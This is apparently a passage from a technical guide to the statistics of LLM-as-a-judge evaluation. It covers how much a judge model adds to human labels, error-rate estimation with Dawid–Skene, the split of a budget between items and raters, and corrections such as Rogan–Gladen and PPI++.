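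A judge's rate of agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how much it adds to them, because much of the agreement can be chance. If people find 90% of a chatbot's replies acceptable, a judge that passes 90% at random will agree with them 82% of the time. Its verdicts are uncorrelated with the human labels, so they add no information.

The gain also depends on how common the behaviour is. The grader in the earlier example of rare behaviour has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of transcripts, each human label combined with this grader is as informative as about five human labels alone. If it occurs in 0.1%, each is as informative as only 1.08, because most of the flags are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, also finds that a corrected judge has the greatest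 advantage over human labels alone when about half the answers are right.

### When the judge is no better than the system it grades

Evaluators most want a judge's help with the newest systems, which may be more capable than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that in this situation a judge can at best double the value of the human labels. Their argument has four premises:

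1. The reference and the judge each give every reply a yes-or-no score.
2. The labelled replies are a random sample.
3. The correction must be right on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and it uses only the two sets of scores, not the content of the replies.
4. The judge agrees with the reference at least half the time, but no more often than the tested system succeeds.

The first three premises imply that no method can have a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The gain therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). The fourth premise implies that ρ² is at most 0.5, which limits the gain to a factor of two.

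The limit arises because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it grades. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, so half its rejections are mistaken. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge is instead equally accurate on right and wrong answers, each label is worth 1.64.

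The gain is smaller still if the judge and the system make the same mistakes. On a task with two possible answers, suppose the system correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge will mark those other answers wrong and all the system's mistakes right. Dorner and colleagues show that each human label is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. Without correction, the judge would also rank such systems in reverse order of accuracy.

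The experiments were consistent with the limit. On MMLU, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it stayed below two for all six systems. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the multiplier was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

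The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. On a multiple-choice test, the judge has to answer the question itself, so judging is about as hard as answering. In other tasks, a mistake may be much easier to spot than to avoid, and a judge could then be more accurate than a stronger system. For rare behaviour, though, the premise can hold even with a very good judge. If a chatbot avoids flattery in 99.9% of its replies, the premise holds for a judge that agrees with people 99% of the time, and the limit applies.

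The limit rises when the judge is more accurate than the system it grades. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2/ε. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes therefore has a limit of eight, though the actual gain may be well below this. For example, if the system is right 90% of the time and the judge 97.5%, the best possible multiplier with yes-or-no scores is 4.5.

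Later work looks for gains where the proof's premises don't hold, so it doesn't contradict the proof. Kim's design drops the second premise by choosing more informative replies to label. Dorner and colleagues had tried something similar by treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately. Six subjects had a multiplier above two when Claude judged GPT-4, but none did when GPT-4 judged Claude. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes the third premise by building information about the judge's hit rate and false-positive rate into the estimate. Reliable outside knowledge of those rates can save labels, but if it is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

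### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate graders' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It requires several graders to assess the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each grader's hit rate and false-positive rate against these answers, and how common the behaviour is.
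3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item contains the behaviour, giving more weight to the more accurate graders.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Weighting graders' labels by their error rates can give a different answer from the majority vote. Suppose half of all replies are flattering. One grader has a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and two others each have a hit rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. If only the accurate grader flags a reply, the odds that it is flattering are (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)² = 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%.

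The method relies on graders making their errors independently, so that they agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same truth. In a simple case, half the replies are flattering and each grader is equally accurate on both kinds. If graders A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their verdicts correlate at 0.48 (A with B), 0.32 (A with C) and 0.24 (B with C). These three numbers are enough to recover A's accuracy:

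√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%

Now suppose B and C tend to make the same mistakes, which raises their correlation to 0.60. Their true accuracies have not changed, but the same calculation gives very different estimates:

| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
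| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The calculation treats all the agreement between B and C as a sign of accuracy, so the best grader now looks like the worst. More replies would not help, but a random set of labels from a trusted source would reveal the problem.

LLM judges share enough errors to make this a serious risk. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Based on the correlation between the models' errors, the 32 votes were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent ones.

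They also compared the spread of the models' answers with that of people's answers. The panel's error was as large as that of a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would match a sample of only 2.4 to 4.0 people. Changing the judges on small panels helped more. Replacing up to two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different errors improved the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but finding those replacements required an answer key.

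### More items or more raters

An evaluator with money for 1,000 human labels could buy one label for each of 1,000 replies or 20 for each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested such choices by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted statistical models to real human ratings, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They used the models to generate a pool of human answers and two artificial systems. One system answered just as people did, and the other was the same except for random changes to some of its answers. They checked which budgets, from 100 to 50,000 ratings, could show that the unaltered system was better.

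The best division depended on the metric. "Accuracy" compares a system's most common answer on each item with people's most common answer. "Total variation" compares the whole spread of answers, so a 60–40 split counts as different from a 95–5 split. The table gives the smallest budget needed to detect the difference when about 30% of the second system's answers were altered.

| Ratings of | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
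|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 answer options | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 answer options | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

A single rater can't reveal how opinion is divided. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, ten raters estimate that share with a standard error of 15 points, and 100 raters reduce the error to five points. Measuring accuracy requires only the most common answer, so labelling new items usually adds more information than adding raters. The exception in the table had 12 answer options, and a few raters may not be enough to identify the most common answer among that many.

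In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary of the study, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten. That advice suits evaluations of the range of human opinion, but for most of the study's accuracy results, one or two raters were best.

Evaluators should not copy the largest rater numbers literally. A budget of 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers a single item, and 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers eight. So few items were enough in the simulation because the weaker system's errors were random. Real systems often fail on particular kinds of request, which eight items could easily miss. The team did not test other patterns of error or check the recommendations on newly collected data.

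*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This seems to contradict the advice to use more raters, but the paper compared only one rating with two. In *Forest vs Tree*, when only 10% of answers were altered, total variation also became less sensitive as the number of raters rose to about ten and improved only after that, so paying for a second rater can be a poor use of money even where paying for a hundredth is worthwhile.

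These simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. In practice one person rates many items, and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, took this into account. For toxic comments, which the same raters had labelled in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

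Prediction-powered inference needs only the average human score. If that average is the target, the margin of error is usually smallest when as many replies as possible are rated by one person each, preferably with many different raters. A reply that 40% of people find flattering then adds 0.4 to the expected count of flattering replies. An evaluator who wants the majority's verdict would count that reply as not flattering, and needs several raters per reply to determine what the majority thinks.

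### What the labels cannot repair

Prediction-powered inference moves the judge's average towards the average human label, whether or not the human labels are right. Suppose 26% of replies are flattering and the judge's average is correct, but people miss the subtler cases and label only 18% as flattering. The correction would replace the correct 26% with 18%. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers can be biased too, and that their labels then need correcting against experts' labels.

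Random inconsistency in the labels also limits what the judge can contribute, because it lowers the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. If the labels have a reliability of 0.67, even a perfect judge can only triple their value.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled replies and the rest, as they may when the two sets come from different systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, passed Gemma's right answers only 9 points more often than its wrong ones, while the gap for Qwen was 38 points.

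| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the result much worse than no correction. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the gap between the hit rate and the false-positive rate, so when that gap is 0.1, a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. PPI++ does not divide by the gap. It was the only method to put Gemma ahead, but it exaggerated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler measured true accuracy on the test questions, so a chance difference between the test questions and the labelled questions may explain part of the error.

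Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between the systems is useful but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the difference in error rates could have been due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval from 8.4 points behind to 5.9 ahead.

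Fiedler therefore recommends separate labels for each system where possible, and weaker claims where the judge is poor. Each new chatbot needs new labels because it writes different replies, but a new judge can score the replies that people have already labelled. Comparing ten chatbots with 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels. If a provider later changes a chatbot, its old labels may no longer reflect the judge's errors on the new replies.
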